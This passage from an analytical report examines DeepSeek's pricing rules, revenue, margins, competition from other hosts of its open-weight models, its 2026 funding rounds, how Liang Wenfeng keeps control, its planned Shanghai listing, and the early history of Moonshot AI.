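An investor asked whether DeepSeek was trying to become another Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, where scientists invented the transistor. Liang rejected the comparison because Bell Labs didn't need to make money, "whereas we explicitly do". He said DeepSeek might one day have to live on its business customers, because it was a company and the government wouldn't give it a cent. A state-backed AI fund did put money into the first round, Fan and Li report, though as an investment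 rather than a gift.

Another investor asked how Liang would balance pure research against the demands of the stock market. He answered that DeepSeek could do both. He hoped for a few hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026 and thought a billion a year might cover research and every other cost. If technical progress stopped altogether, DeepSeek could focus entirely on selling API access to its models, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company.

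These hopes were optimistic. DeepSeek's revenue up to July was far short of either figure, and by then its infrastructure alone had cost more than a billion dollars. Liang's answer also changes the meaning of "AGI first". He told the investors that a full turn to commerce was very distant, and that building AGI first would eventually lead to a much larger business. He never said that DeepSeek would do without profit, so an investor who cared only about money could accept his plan.

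Liang was probably asking investors for patience more than for money. Liu reports that DeepSeek had already chosen most of them before the meeting, which gave him less reason to flatter them. But most were giving up their votes and any quick exit, so it helped to persuade them in advance that the neglected products and low prices were deliberate.

There is good evidence that Liang did not invent the goal of AGI for these investors. He had set the same goal in 2023, when venture capitalists wouldn't support it. In November 2025, before DeepSeek had raised any outside money, its researcher Chen Deli told an audience in Wuzhen that AGI had been the fundamental goal from the beginning, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). Borrowing from Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, Liang told the investors that a company's vision matters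 most, and that it consists of what the company does rather than a slogan on the wall. DeepSeek does fairly well by that standard, since it left its app free, let its lead slip away, and gave away its models while High-Flyer was still funding it.

The commitment is harder to see in DeepSeek's newer work, because coding agents serve both research and revenue. Earlier in 2026 the company formed a team called Harness, named after the software that surrounds a model and lets it carry out complicated tasks. The team was meant to compete with American labs' coding agents, according to Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek випускає покращений агент кодування з метою конкуренції з Anthropic*. In early November it released Super-Agent, which can follow developers' group chats and suggest fixes without being asked. DeepSeek made the code public and presented it as a research prototype, according to TechNode's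 *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026). The release fits what Liang had said in May, but it is also a sensible way to enter a profitable market.

So far, Liang's promise is credible as an order of priorities, and DeepSeek gave up income for it while he and his fund could afford the loss. But the promise does not bind the company. Keeping it would mean giving up more income if paying customers and researchers needed the same chips, or if continual learning made no progress for years while the API business grew. Liang told the investors what he would do if all progress stopped, but not how long he would wait before deciding that it had.

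## How DeepSeek earns money from open-weight models

DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, run them and sell access to them without paying. After R1 came out in 2025, many Chinese companies and government offices connected it to their internal systems, and DeepSeek earned nothing from the copies they ran on their own machines. Yet Liang told investors that businesses were its biggest source of revenue. ChinaTalk concludes that these businesses must be paying for tokens through DeepSeek's API.

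Customers pay DeepSeek to run its open-weight models because running a large model themselves is expensive. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters, and just holding them takes a server full of expensive chips. Each request costs less when the chips handle many at once, but few companies have enough requests to keep a server busy all day. Most customers therefore rent access to the model, either from DeepSeek or from any other company that has downloaded the weights. These other hosts don't have to pay for the research behind the model, so DeepSeek has to keep its prices low enough to retain customers while still covering its research costs.

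### The ten-month rule

At the May 2026 investor meeting, Liang explained how DeepSeek applies his idea of restraint to pricing. It sets API prices so that a batch of servers bought at market price earns back its cost in ten months. A server that costs 1 million yuan should therefore bring in 100,000 yuan a month, or 6 million yuan over five years at the same prices. Liang called this a sixfold profit, but it is sixfold revenue, and DeepSeek still has to pay for electricity and staff out of it. In the transcript from 虎嗅网, he mentions both three and five years as the period over which accountants spread a server's cost. Over three years, the revenue would be only 3.6 times the cost.

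Liang concluded that open release doesn't affect DeepSeek's income as long as it settles for charging six times its costs, according to 李 and 温. In his example, DeepSeek spends 1 million yuan on a server and charges 6 million for the tokens it serves. Another host can undercut DeepSeek if it can serve the same tokens for less than 6 million. A host whose software is so inefficient that it needs seven servers to do the same work would spend 7 million and lose money. But if DeepSeek charged 100 million, a host with twenty times DeepSeek's costs could spend 20 million, charge 30 million and still be far cheaper.

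That conclusion is too strong. Liang said Alibaba's or Tencent's costs were probably several times DeepSeek's because they lacked its optimisations, but "several" may mean fewer than six. A host with three times DeepSeek's costs would spend 3 million yuan. It could charge 4 million, a third less than DeepSeek, and still make a profit over five years. But it would need 45 months to earn back the cost of its hardware, and newer chips could make the old ones uncompetitive long before then. The rule therefore makes hosting DeepSeek's models a poor business for inefficient companies, though an efficient or patient company could still do it.

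DeepSeek's accounts suggest that it priced this way in early 2026. Its gross margin on API sales from January to July was 82.9%, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. If a server earns six times its cost over five years, hardware costs are a sixth of revenue, which leaves a margin of 83.3%. The close match is partly luck, because direct costs also include electricity and DeepSeek rents some of its servers. For comparison, OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic expected 63% for the year.

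DeepSeek's overall gross margin was only 44.6%, probably because the free chatbot uses chips and brings in almost no revenue. If nearly all revenue came from the API, serving the chatbot cost about 180 million yuan in seven months, or roughly 0.2 yuan a month for each of its about 130 million users.

### The 545% figure

DeepSeek calculated the theoretical 545% profit it published in February 2025 in a similar way, by pricing one day's use of V3 and R1 at R1's full rate. The Decoder gives the number of tokens, and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives the prices. DeepSeek charged less for 56.3% of the input because it had already processed the same text and cached the results.

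| Type of token | Billions in one day | R1 price per million | Theoretical income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 | $0.14 | about $48,000 |
| New input | 266 | $0.55 | about $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | about $368,000 |

The exact total was $562,027. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 chips that day, which cost $87,072 at a rent of $2 an hour each. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, or 545% of the cost. Income was about 6.5 times cost, close to the ratio Liang described a year later. The two calculations differ slightly because the rent for a chip already includes its owner's profit.

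A year at that day's level of use would have brought in $205 million at R1's prices, but actual income was far lower because DeepSeek gave away or discounted much of that use. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* puts revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at $70.7 million, about ten times the total for 2025, which implies about $7 million for 2025. The chips alone would have cost $32 million for a year at that day's level of use, so although the 545% figure showed what the technology could earn, DeepSeek was almost certainly losing money on serving users at the time.

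The calculation also leaves out an advantage DeepSeek has over many hosts. At night, when fewer people used its models, it moved machines to research and training. A host without a research lab has to find other work for its chips in those hours or pay for them while they sit idle.

### Prices in 2026

DeepSeek changed its prices three times in the five months after it released V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April 2026. The table shows what it charged for V4-Pro and then for the model that replaced it, in dollars per million tokens.

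| Date | Model | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | V4-Pro at launch | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| May | V4-Pro after the cut | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| August, off-peak | V4-Pro | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| August, peak | V4-Pro | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| September, off-peak | V4.1-Flash | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| September, peak | V4.1-Flash | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The launch price comes from Apidog, which makes tools for software developers. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had priced one model high because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter. The transcript garbles the model's name, but V4-Pro fits, since DeepSeek later listed it at $0.435 and $0.87, exactly a quarter of the launch price.

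In August the peak price of output rose above its launch price, though the price of new input stayed below its own. Peak hours run from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, so American customers pay the lower rate during their working day.

V4.1-Flash then made the models cheaper to serve. It uses 8 billion of its parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The data it stores about earlier text takes up a quarter as much of the chips' fast memory as in the previous generation. DeepSeek (2026) said that V4.1-Flash had beaten V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed in tests by several parties, and the company moved V4-Pro's customers to the new model until a V4.1-Pro was ready.

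DeepSeek released the V4.1-Flash-1017 update on 17 October. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many hosts, still listed it at $0.15 and $0.60 until mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026).

Rivals charge much more than DeepSeek. In August 2026, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 5, 张 reports. Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). Even at peak hours, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash costs less than a twelfth as much as Kimi K3.

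In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash led on several programming and automation tasks but trailed Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on graduate-level science (刘, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, 2026). A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per task if it needs more tokens to finish.

### Does demand respond to price?

One participant in the May meeting wrote in the chat that earning back the cost of the hardware in ten months was too much profit. Liang agreed that DeepSeek had room to cut prices, but saw no point. He argued that customers would buy about the same number of tokens whether the price rose or fell from that level, so doubling it would nearly double revenue. A cut would attract few new customers, because everyone who wanted the models could already afford them.

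The August price rise was a rough test of this. Output prices for both V4 models rose to about 4.5 times their old level at peak hours and 2.3 times at other hours. In mid-July, DeepSeek's annualised revenue was between $400 million and $500 million, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). By late September it was $1 billion, an increase that The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes to the price rise and the models' continued popularity.

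Revenue would not have doubled if most customers had left. But use was already growing quickly, and DeepSeek cut prices again in September, so these figures can't isolate the effect of price. Liang was also talking about total demand for tokens, and after a price rise a customer might buy just as many tokens from another company that hosts the model.

The price rise is hard to reconcile with the ten-month rule. Based on output prices alone, servers that paid for themselves in ten months at May's prices would take a little over four months at August's off-peak prices and about two at peak prices. Server costs had also risen, but by much less. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", so it was probably short of chips and raised prices to limit demand. Liang's rule described what he considered a fair profit, and DeepSeek charged more when it had a reason to.

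### Revenue and the billion-dollar target

DeepSeek had reached the $1 billion a year that Liang said in May would cover all its costs. He gave investors the figure, according to The News International's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek hits $1 billion annualized revenue run rate* (2026). At that pace, DeepSeek would bring in about $330 million from September to December, roughly what he had hoped to earn from businesses in all of 2026.

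DeepSeek's July figure of $400 million in annualised revenue probably reflects a very short period or includes money that customers had paid in advance. It equals about $33 million a month, and two months at that rate would account for nearly everything the company earned from January to July.

On paper, revenue of $1 billion a year could cover DeepSeek's costs. Its net loss of 715 million yuan and gross profit of 212 million imply that costs beyond the cost of sales were about 930 million yuan over seven months, or roughly $240 million a year. At a gross margin of 44.6%, $1 billion of revenue would leave $446 million to cover those costs.

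DeepSeek's cash spending is much higher, as the 11 billion yuan it spent on infrastructure by July works out to about $2.8 billion a year. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns against reading that spending as a loss. But the cost of the servers will appear in DeepSeek's accounts over the next few years, so $1 billion may soon be too little even in accounting terms.

### Hosts that charge less

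Cheaper hosts exist, despite what Liang told investors. In May 2025, about two months after DeepSeek disclosed its costs, engineers ran its model on 96 H100 chips with the free software SGLang and nearly matched DeepSeek's speed. They put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, a fifth of what DeepSeek charged, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). Foreign hosts also pay far less for chips than Chinese hosts do, so they can roughly match DeepSeek's costs even if they are less efficient.

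The hosting company Doubleword charges $0.09 for new input and $0.18 for output on V4-Flash, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Flash*. DeepSeek charged $0.14 and $0.28 in the spring, and its output price after August was at least twice as high. But Doubleword charges more for cached input, at $0.02 compared with DeepSeek's $0.0028 in the spring and $0.007 off-peak after August. The cached price matters for coding agents, which resend the same files and instructions at every step.

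Suppose an agent reads 20 million tokens, 19 million of them from the cache, and writes 200,000. DeepSeek would have charged $0.25 for this job in the spring, and $0.49 off-peak or $0.97 at peak after it raised prices in August. Doubleword would charge $0.51, about twice DeepSeek's spring price, even though its prices for new input and output were lower all along. Doubleword also mainly sells delayed answers and has limited capacity for immediate ones. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek cut its off-peak price for cached input to $0.003 per million tokens, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026).

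The newer model also has cheaper hosts. On 15 November OpenRouter listed V4.1-Flash at $0.051 and $0.203, about a third of DeepSeek's off-peak rate. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (2026), an automated price report, attributes the change to DeepSeek, but it probably picked up another host's offer. If DeepSeek still charges about six times its costs, a host at that price breaks even only if its costs are at most twice DeepSeek's. The host may instead have been selling at a loss to use idle chips. The output price listed for the October update jumped between $0.11 and $0.50 four times in five days that month, which looks more like discounting than a change in costs.

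DeepSeek's best protection against other companies that host its models is the time they need to learn to run each new design efficiently. SemiAnalysis found that V4 ran badly on AMD's chips when it came out, but that AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days. DeepSeek's lead over these hosts may last only weeks or months, but it gets a new one whenever it changes the design. Liang also wanted efficient designs for research, because they let DeepSeek train a larger model with the same chips.

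### Who pays for the research

The ten-month rule counts only the hardware that serves customers. Liang said the period allowed for risk and earlier investment, but he didn't say how much of the price was for research. In practice, the most DeepSeek can earn per token for research is the gap between its serving costs and the price at which customers would switch to another company hosting its models. Its research spending is limited to that gap times the number of tokens it sells. As other hosts improve, the gap shrinks, so DeepSeek needs to sell more tokens or keep lowering its costs. In the first seven months of 2026, it kept about 83 of every 100 yuan in API revenue after direct costs, but still made a loss.

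### Do low prices squeeze rivals?

Rai reports talk of a DeepSeek "death zone", where more expensive or weaker models can't survive. Rai also reports doubts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's stock-market plans. Liang knew his prices hurt competitors. He told investors they wouldn't cheer a price cut as his own staff had, because a company that halves its price also halves its annualised revenue. He also thought China had too many companies building large models and that three or four would be enough.

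Predatory pricing means selling below cost until rivals give up, then raising prices. DeepSeek's API doesn't fit that description, since customers paid nearly six times the direct cost of serving them. DeepSeek raised API prices in August, but its main rivals were still in business, and it lowered prices again within four weeks. The free chatbot is closer to predatory pricing, because DeepSeek pays for it out of API profits and investors' money.

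Still, a price that is profitable for DeepSeek can ruin a company with higher costs, whether or not Liang intends it. Moonshot and Zhipu also need revenue to pay for research, and each has to persuade customers that its models are worth the extra money. Liang said other start-ups had little reason to cut costs because they would then earn less, but competition from DeepSeek gives them a reason to do so.

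## Why DeepSeek took outside money, and on what terms

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders for its first three years, and in 2024 Liang said that money was not its problem. In April 2026 he opened talks with investors. By the end of October DeepSeek had raised about 156 billion yuan in two rounds, including 20 billion of his own money.

### What High-Flyer could no longer pay for

Compute was DeepSeek's largest expense. The company spent 11 billion yuan on infrastructure from January to July 2026, about nine times what High-Flyer had paid for both of its Firefly clusters. Some of that money may have come from the first funding round, which closed in June, but the hedge fund could hardly have kept up that pace alone. Liang also wanted to build far larger models. According to 李 and 温, he told investors in May that even all of the 50 billion yuan DeepSeek was raising wouldn't be enough to train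 a model as big as the world's largest. He thought training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research.

Labelled data costs less than chips, but in May half of DeepSeek's core researchers were spending time labelling examples. With more money, the company could hire others to do this work. On 7 September it announced plans to recruit 150 people, when it had about 300 employees, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026).

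Rivals were also hiring DeepSeek's researchers. The same article lists ByteDance and Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, among the companies that had recently hired some of them. 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), which draws on Reuters, describes frequent offers of high pay from both. Neither article names the researchers or gives a number, so the damage is hard to judge. In May Liang had said DeepSeek's staff turnover was lower than its competitors'. That could still be true, because in a lab of 300 people a few departures can set back a project without raising turnover much.

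### How a funding round helps to keep staff

Liang told the investors that he could compromise on everything except the stability of his team. He said that DeepSeek would certainly achieve AGI if its most important people stayed, and that money and other resources were not the real difficulty. He considered losing these people the company's greatest risk, according to *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026). He added that the funding round had greatly reduced this risk because employees now had share options.

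Outside investment gave DeepSeek's employees a way to value their stock options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Before 2026 no outsider had paid for a DeepSeek share, so an employee with an offer from ByteDance, whose shares already change hands privately, could only guess what DeepSeek's were worth. If DeepSeek is worth 400 billion yuan, options on 0.01% of it cover shares worth 40 million yuan. The second round reduced that percentage by about a sixth but raised the company's value to 615.5 billion yuan, so the same shares would now be worth about 51 million. The employee still has to pay the fixed price and find a way to sell the shares.

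This may have been the main reason for raising money at first. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the figure discussed in April was at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. That would have covered less than six weeks of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending at its 2026 pace. A round of that size could have set a price for the staff's options, but it would have done little to relieve the shortage of compute. Investors then competed to take part, and two months later DeepSeek raised about 25 times as much. Liang probably began raising money for his staff's sake, then decided to raise enough to pay for chips as well.

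The options didn't end the problem. The reports about ByteDance and Xiaomi came later, in September. Sources told Reuters that by then Liang wanted to use money from a stock-market listing to offer his core researchers better share awards.

### The first round

The first round closed in June 2026. The amounts below come from 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026), and all of them are approximate.

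| Investor | What it is | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek's founder | 20 |
| Tencent | Owner of WeChat | 10 |
| CATL and an associated fund | Battery maker | 5 |
| NetEase | Games company | 3 |
| JD.com | Online retailer | 3 |
| Monolith | Venture capital firm | 3 |
| IDG Capital | Venture capital firm | 3 |
| Loyal Valley Capital | Investment firm | 1.5 |
| Shixiang | Investment firm | 1.5 |
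| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | State fund | 0.98 |

These add up to 51 billion yuan, of which outsiders supplied 31 billion. An English article from the Chinese outlet 36Kr gives yuan amounts ten times too high, an easy mistake because large sums in Chinese are counted in units of 100 million. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, gives the correct figures in its account of the round, which is in both Chinese and English.

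Before the deal closed, people expected a state fund for the chip industry to lead it, Jiang reports, but Liang turned out to be the largest investor. His 20 billion was 39% of the money. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) calls that a controlling share, but it was less than half, and he didn't need it for control because the terms gave nearly all the other investors no votes. His money mainly kept outsiders from owning more of the future profits, and it also showed them that he was taking the same risk. He could not easily have paid for the whole round himself. Bloomberg estimated his wealth at $36 billion afterwards, according to Fan and Li, but much of that was presumably his stake in DeepSeek, which he couldn't spend.

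Reports disagree about what DeepSeek was worth. Reuters gave a range of $52 billion to $59 billion, and Jiang's source said about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion) after the investment. Sinocism's text gives 367.5 billion yuan before the investment, which implies about 418 billion after. 刘 estimated a lower value, 325 billion to 351 billion yuan, from the disclosures of three listed companies that had invested indirectly. Some of the disagreement probably comes from mixing up the values before and after the investment. The ends of Reuters' range are about $7 billion apart, roughly what DeepSeek raised, so they may be the before and after values for the same deal.

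### How Liang keeps control

Korrun, a Chinese bag maker, invested in DeepSeek indirectly. Its subsidiary put 40 million yuan into a fund run by Monolith. The fund put all of its 2.9 billion yuan into a limited partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, which invested in DeepSeek, according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出* (林, 2026). Chengli's other partners include Tencent, NetEase, JD.com and Zhong Shanshan, the founder of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring.

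In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners only supply money. Liang manages Chengli, the partnership that owns the DeepSeek shares, so he decides how to vote them. Monolith and Tencent own parts of Chengli, which entitles them to a share of any gains but not to a vote at DeepSeek. Korrun is one step further removed because it invested in one of Chengli's investors. Liang therefore controls the votes that come with the outsiders' money, and raising more money this way doesn't weaken his control.

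For the second round, DeepSeek used another partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan. Liang owns 99% of its managing partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce. He took his name off Chengyan's list of partners in November, according to STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), but still controls the partnership through Chengce.

The first round's investors also agreed not to sell their shares for five years. People close to Liang said he wanted to screen out anyone looking for a quick profit, according to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*. His team asked to check the identity of everyone behind the investing funds, so that the shares wouldn't end up with unknown owners. In return, investors get financial information that the public doesn't, and the right to invest first in later rounds. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), a commentary based on earlier press reports, adds that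 the investors have no board seats.

The state AI fund got different terms. It invested directly in DeepSeek, can vote, and can sell before the five years are up. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, its 980 million yuan would buy about a quarter of one percent, so it can't outvote Liang. 虎嗅 says Liang has 100% of the votes, which can't be exactly right if the fund has some, but the difference is tiny. The exception matters mainly because it suggests that he could not, or did not want to, impose the same conditions on the central government's fund.

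Most of what is known about these terms comes from The Information, which relied on two unnamed sources. Reuters said at the time, in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, that it could not immediately verify the report. Company records and listed investors' disclosures have since confirmed the partnerships, but the claims about the lock-up and the fund's special rights still depend on the original two sources.

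Some investors refused. One who had taken part in the negotiations told 刘 that DeepSeek's ability was among the best in the world, but that it had disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors could eventually sell their stakes. That objection is reasonable for an investor with clients, since it would be committing their money for five years based on Liang's judgement.

### The second round

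Talks on a second round began weeks after the first closed. In July DeepSeek sought to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. Then the transcript of the May meeting spread online. Around 25 July the company told some prospective investors that they would not be signing in the next few days as planned. Fan and Li attribute the pause partly to Liang's frustration at the reports about his remarks.

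When DeepSeek resumed fundraising after the pause, it sought 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 500 billion and hoped to sign in late August. It later raised the target to about 100 billion because of strong demand, and finally to about 105.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The round closed in October, and *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes it as one of China's largest ever.

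DeepSeek had strong bargaining power throughout. First-round investors got priority. Some newcomers asked for better terms through the funds they were investing with, but were mostly told there was nothing to negotiate, according to STAR Market Daily. DeepSeek gave them few documents. It also turned down one investor that several funds had wanted to bring in.

In November DeepSeek registered Hangzhou Chengyan as a new shareholder, with 17.3% of the company. The records list 31 new partners in Chengyan. The table shows some of the largest, with the amount each would have paid if the partnership received 104.5 billion yuan.

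| Partner | Share of Chengyan | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
| CATL, through three funds | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
| China Mobile | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities' investment arm | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| Monolith | 7.1740% | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.7826% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.8696% | 3.0 |

The total is calculated from Monolith's investment. STAR Market Daily reports that Monolith's fund put in about 7.5 billion yuan for 7.174% of Chengyan, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion yuan (7.5 billion divided by 0.07174). This is probably close, because the other partners' percentages of that total also come out as round sums. It is 1 billion yuan less than the reported 105.5 billion. The difference might have come from an investor outside the partnership, as the state AI fund was in June, or one of the reported figures may be wrong.

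The reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan is also consistent with the price of the stake. If 104.5 billion yuan bought 17.3% of DeepSeek, the whole company was worth about 604 billion, within 2% of the reported figure.

Even the largest outsiders own little of the company. Tencent's second-round investment works out at about 1.7% of DeepSeek, so it would have had few votes even on ordinary terms. But most of the industrial investors hope to work with DeepSeek on technology or products, STAR Market Daily reports, and some of the internet companies will do business with it. Despite the partnership structure, they can still press for what they want as customers and business partners.

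### What the state bought

State-owned companies invested much more in October than the AI fund had in June. Based on the totals above, China Mobile and China Telecom together put in about 11 billion yuan. CITIC Securities, which belongs to a state-owned group, put in another 8 billion through its investment arm. All three invested in Chengyan, where Liang's company makes the decisions, so unlike the AI fund, they got neither a direct stake nor a vote.

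One state investor stayed out because its own rules didn't allow it to invest through such a structure, STAR Market Daily reports. DeepSeek evidently preferred to go without that investor's money rather than make another exception.

But the government doesn't need shares to influence DeepSeek. It makes the rules for AI services, and the exchange and the securities regulator decide whether the company may list. A large state stake could make officials more willing to help DeepSeek with chips or electricity, and more likely to expect favours in return. Neither round's reported terms cover such favours. If officials wanted DeepSeek to put Chinese chips or government customers ahead of its own research, Liang's majority would only make it easier for him to agree.

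### The Shanghai listing

Liang told investors in May that he and his first few dozen colleagues had not founded DeepSeek to take it public, but two months later it was preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. 林 reported that it might file by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027.

Before a Chinese company can apply to list, it must normally go through "tutoring", in which a securities firm prepares it for the rules on listed companies. Reuters reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities for this, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). 金融界 reported the same day that CITIC had begun examining DeepSeek but that the two had not yet signed a formal tutoring agreement. At that point, the companies had not settled how much to raise or at what valuation.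 On 19 November, STAR Market Daily reported that preparations were still in progress, with a formal start planned before the end of the year.

CITIC is now preparing DeepSeek to list, and its investment arm owns about 1.3% of the company through Chengyan. A successful listing would earn CITIC fees and a gain on its shares, so it has a financial reason to take a favourable view of DeepSeek's prospects.

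A listing would give DeepSeek another source of money for chips and let employees eventually sell their shares on a public market. It would also force the company to publish its accounts regularly. So far, outsiders have learned about its revenue and losses mainly through leaks.

### Do the terms protect the AGI aim?

The reported terms protect Liang's freedom to decide what DeepSeek does, but they don't oblige the company to pursue AGI, release its models or keep its prices low. The investors can't make him build a super-app, but they also couldn't stop him if he decided to build one. If he died or left, whoever took over his stake in Chengce would control the partnership's votes and might want something quite different.

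Liang does want AGI, and his control helps to protect that aim. Shareholders with votes could have pushed him to charge for the chatbot or start generating videos, and the lock-up removes the threat that they will sell if he refuses. Most of the profit DeepSeek gives up would also have been his. 虎嗅 reported in July that he was entitled to 84.29% of DeepSeek's economic benefits. The second round would have cut this to about 70%, or somewhat less if the figure dates from before the first round.

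A stock-market listing would test this more than the private rounds have. Public shareholders would probably still have too few votes to defeat Liang, but their opinion of the company would set the share price every day. If the price fell by half, employees' options would lose at least half their value, and ByteDance's offers would look better. Liang would then have to choose between the research he thinks is right and the steady team he says he can't do without. Some researchers might stay out of conviction alone, as some did before 2026. But the more he relies on shares to keep them, the more he has to care what investors think.

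The first-round investors' five-year lock-up ends in mid-2031. 虎嗅 warns that staff options could become available at around the same time, so investors and researchers might leave together. That risk is greatest if DeepSeek has neither solved continual learning nor built a profitable business by then. If AGI takes ten years from 2024, the longest of Liang's guesses, these investors will be free to sell about three years before it arrives.

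## Moonshot AI: from an advertised chatbot to models and agents

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in April 2023 with Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin to pursue AGI. The company took outside money within two months, whereas DeepSeek operated for three years before doing so. By June, investors including the venture capital firms HongShan and ZhenFund had put in more than $200 million, at a valuation of $300 million after the investment, according to 金融界. One of these figures is probably wrong, because together they would mean that the investors owned two-thirds of the new company.

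Yang took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and taught at Tsinghua. One of his own teachers at Tsinghua was Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, who has called Yang the most talented student he had met in recent years, according to DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？*. Moonshot's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Yang had no hedge fund to finance Moonshot's research, so investors paid for it from the start.

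### Paying for an audience

Moonshot launched its Kimi chatbot in October 2023. Kimi stood out because users could give it up to 200,000 Chinese characters at once, enough for a whole legal contract or financial filing. Alibaba led a funding round of more than $1 billion in February 2024, and Moonshot spent roughly $100 million on advertising that year, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a profile written for investors. The advertising spending was about eighteen times DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of training V3.

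At its peak Kimi had more than 20 million monthly users, so Moonshot had spent about $5 on advertising for each of them. These users had little reason to stay, because Alibaba and the search company Baidu soon offered models that could also handle very long texts, and then DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's chatbot passed 100 million monthly users within about two months without a comparable advertising campaign. Kimi's audience fell by 55%, to roughly 9 million at the end of 2025.

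Moonshot could hardly have regained those users by spending money. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also give their assistants away, and can fund them with revenue from advertising, online shopping and games. These three companies now hold most of the Chinese market. QuestMobile reports that ByteDance's Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, more than three times as many as DeepSeek, and that Alibaba's Qwen had also overtaken DeepSeek by May. At the end of 2025, Kimi had about 2% as many users as Doubao had in September 2026. Kimi has grown since then, but Sacra reports that more than 70% of the users who joined after the release of K3 were outside China.

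Alibaba and Tencent also own part of Moonshot, so two of its main backers were competing with the chatbot their money had helped advertise. Either company could gain from the success of its own chatbot or Moonshot's, while Moonshot could gain only from the success of its own.

R1 also showed that a strong open-weight model could attract more attention than an advertising campaign. That attention didn't last in the consumer market, where DeepSeek soon lost its lead to Doubao. Developers and companies were a better target for a small lab, because they pay for each use and compare models more carefully. Moonshot cut its advertising and began selling to them.

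### What Moonshot sells now

In July 2025, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model designed to work as an agent. American hosting companies such as Fireworks AI and Together AI began to offer Kimi models. K2.5 followed in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July.

Moonshot started charging for K2 in October 2025, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*. Unnamed sources told TechNode (2026) that K2.5 then earned more in 20 days than the whole company had in 2025. But Moonshot probably earned little in 2025. Its annualised revenue did not reach $100 million until early March 2026, and at that rate 20 days bring in about $5.5 million. Unless many customers paid in advance, the company therefore earned less than that in all of 2025. DeepSeek, which had barely tried to sell anything, earned about $7 million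 that year.

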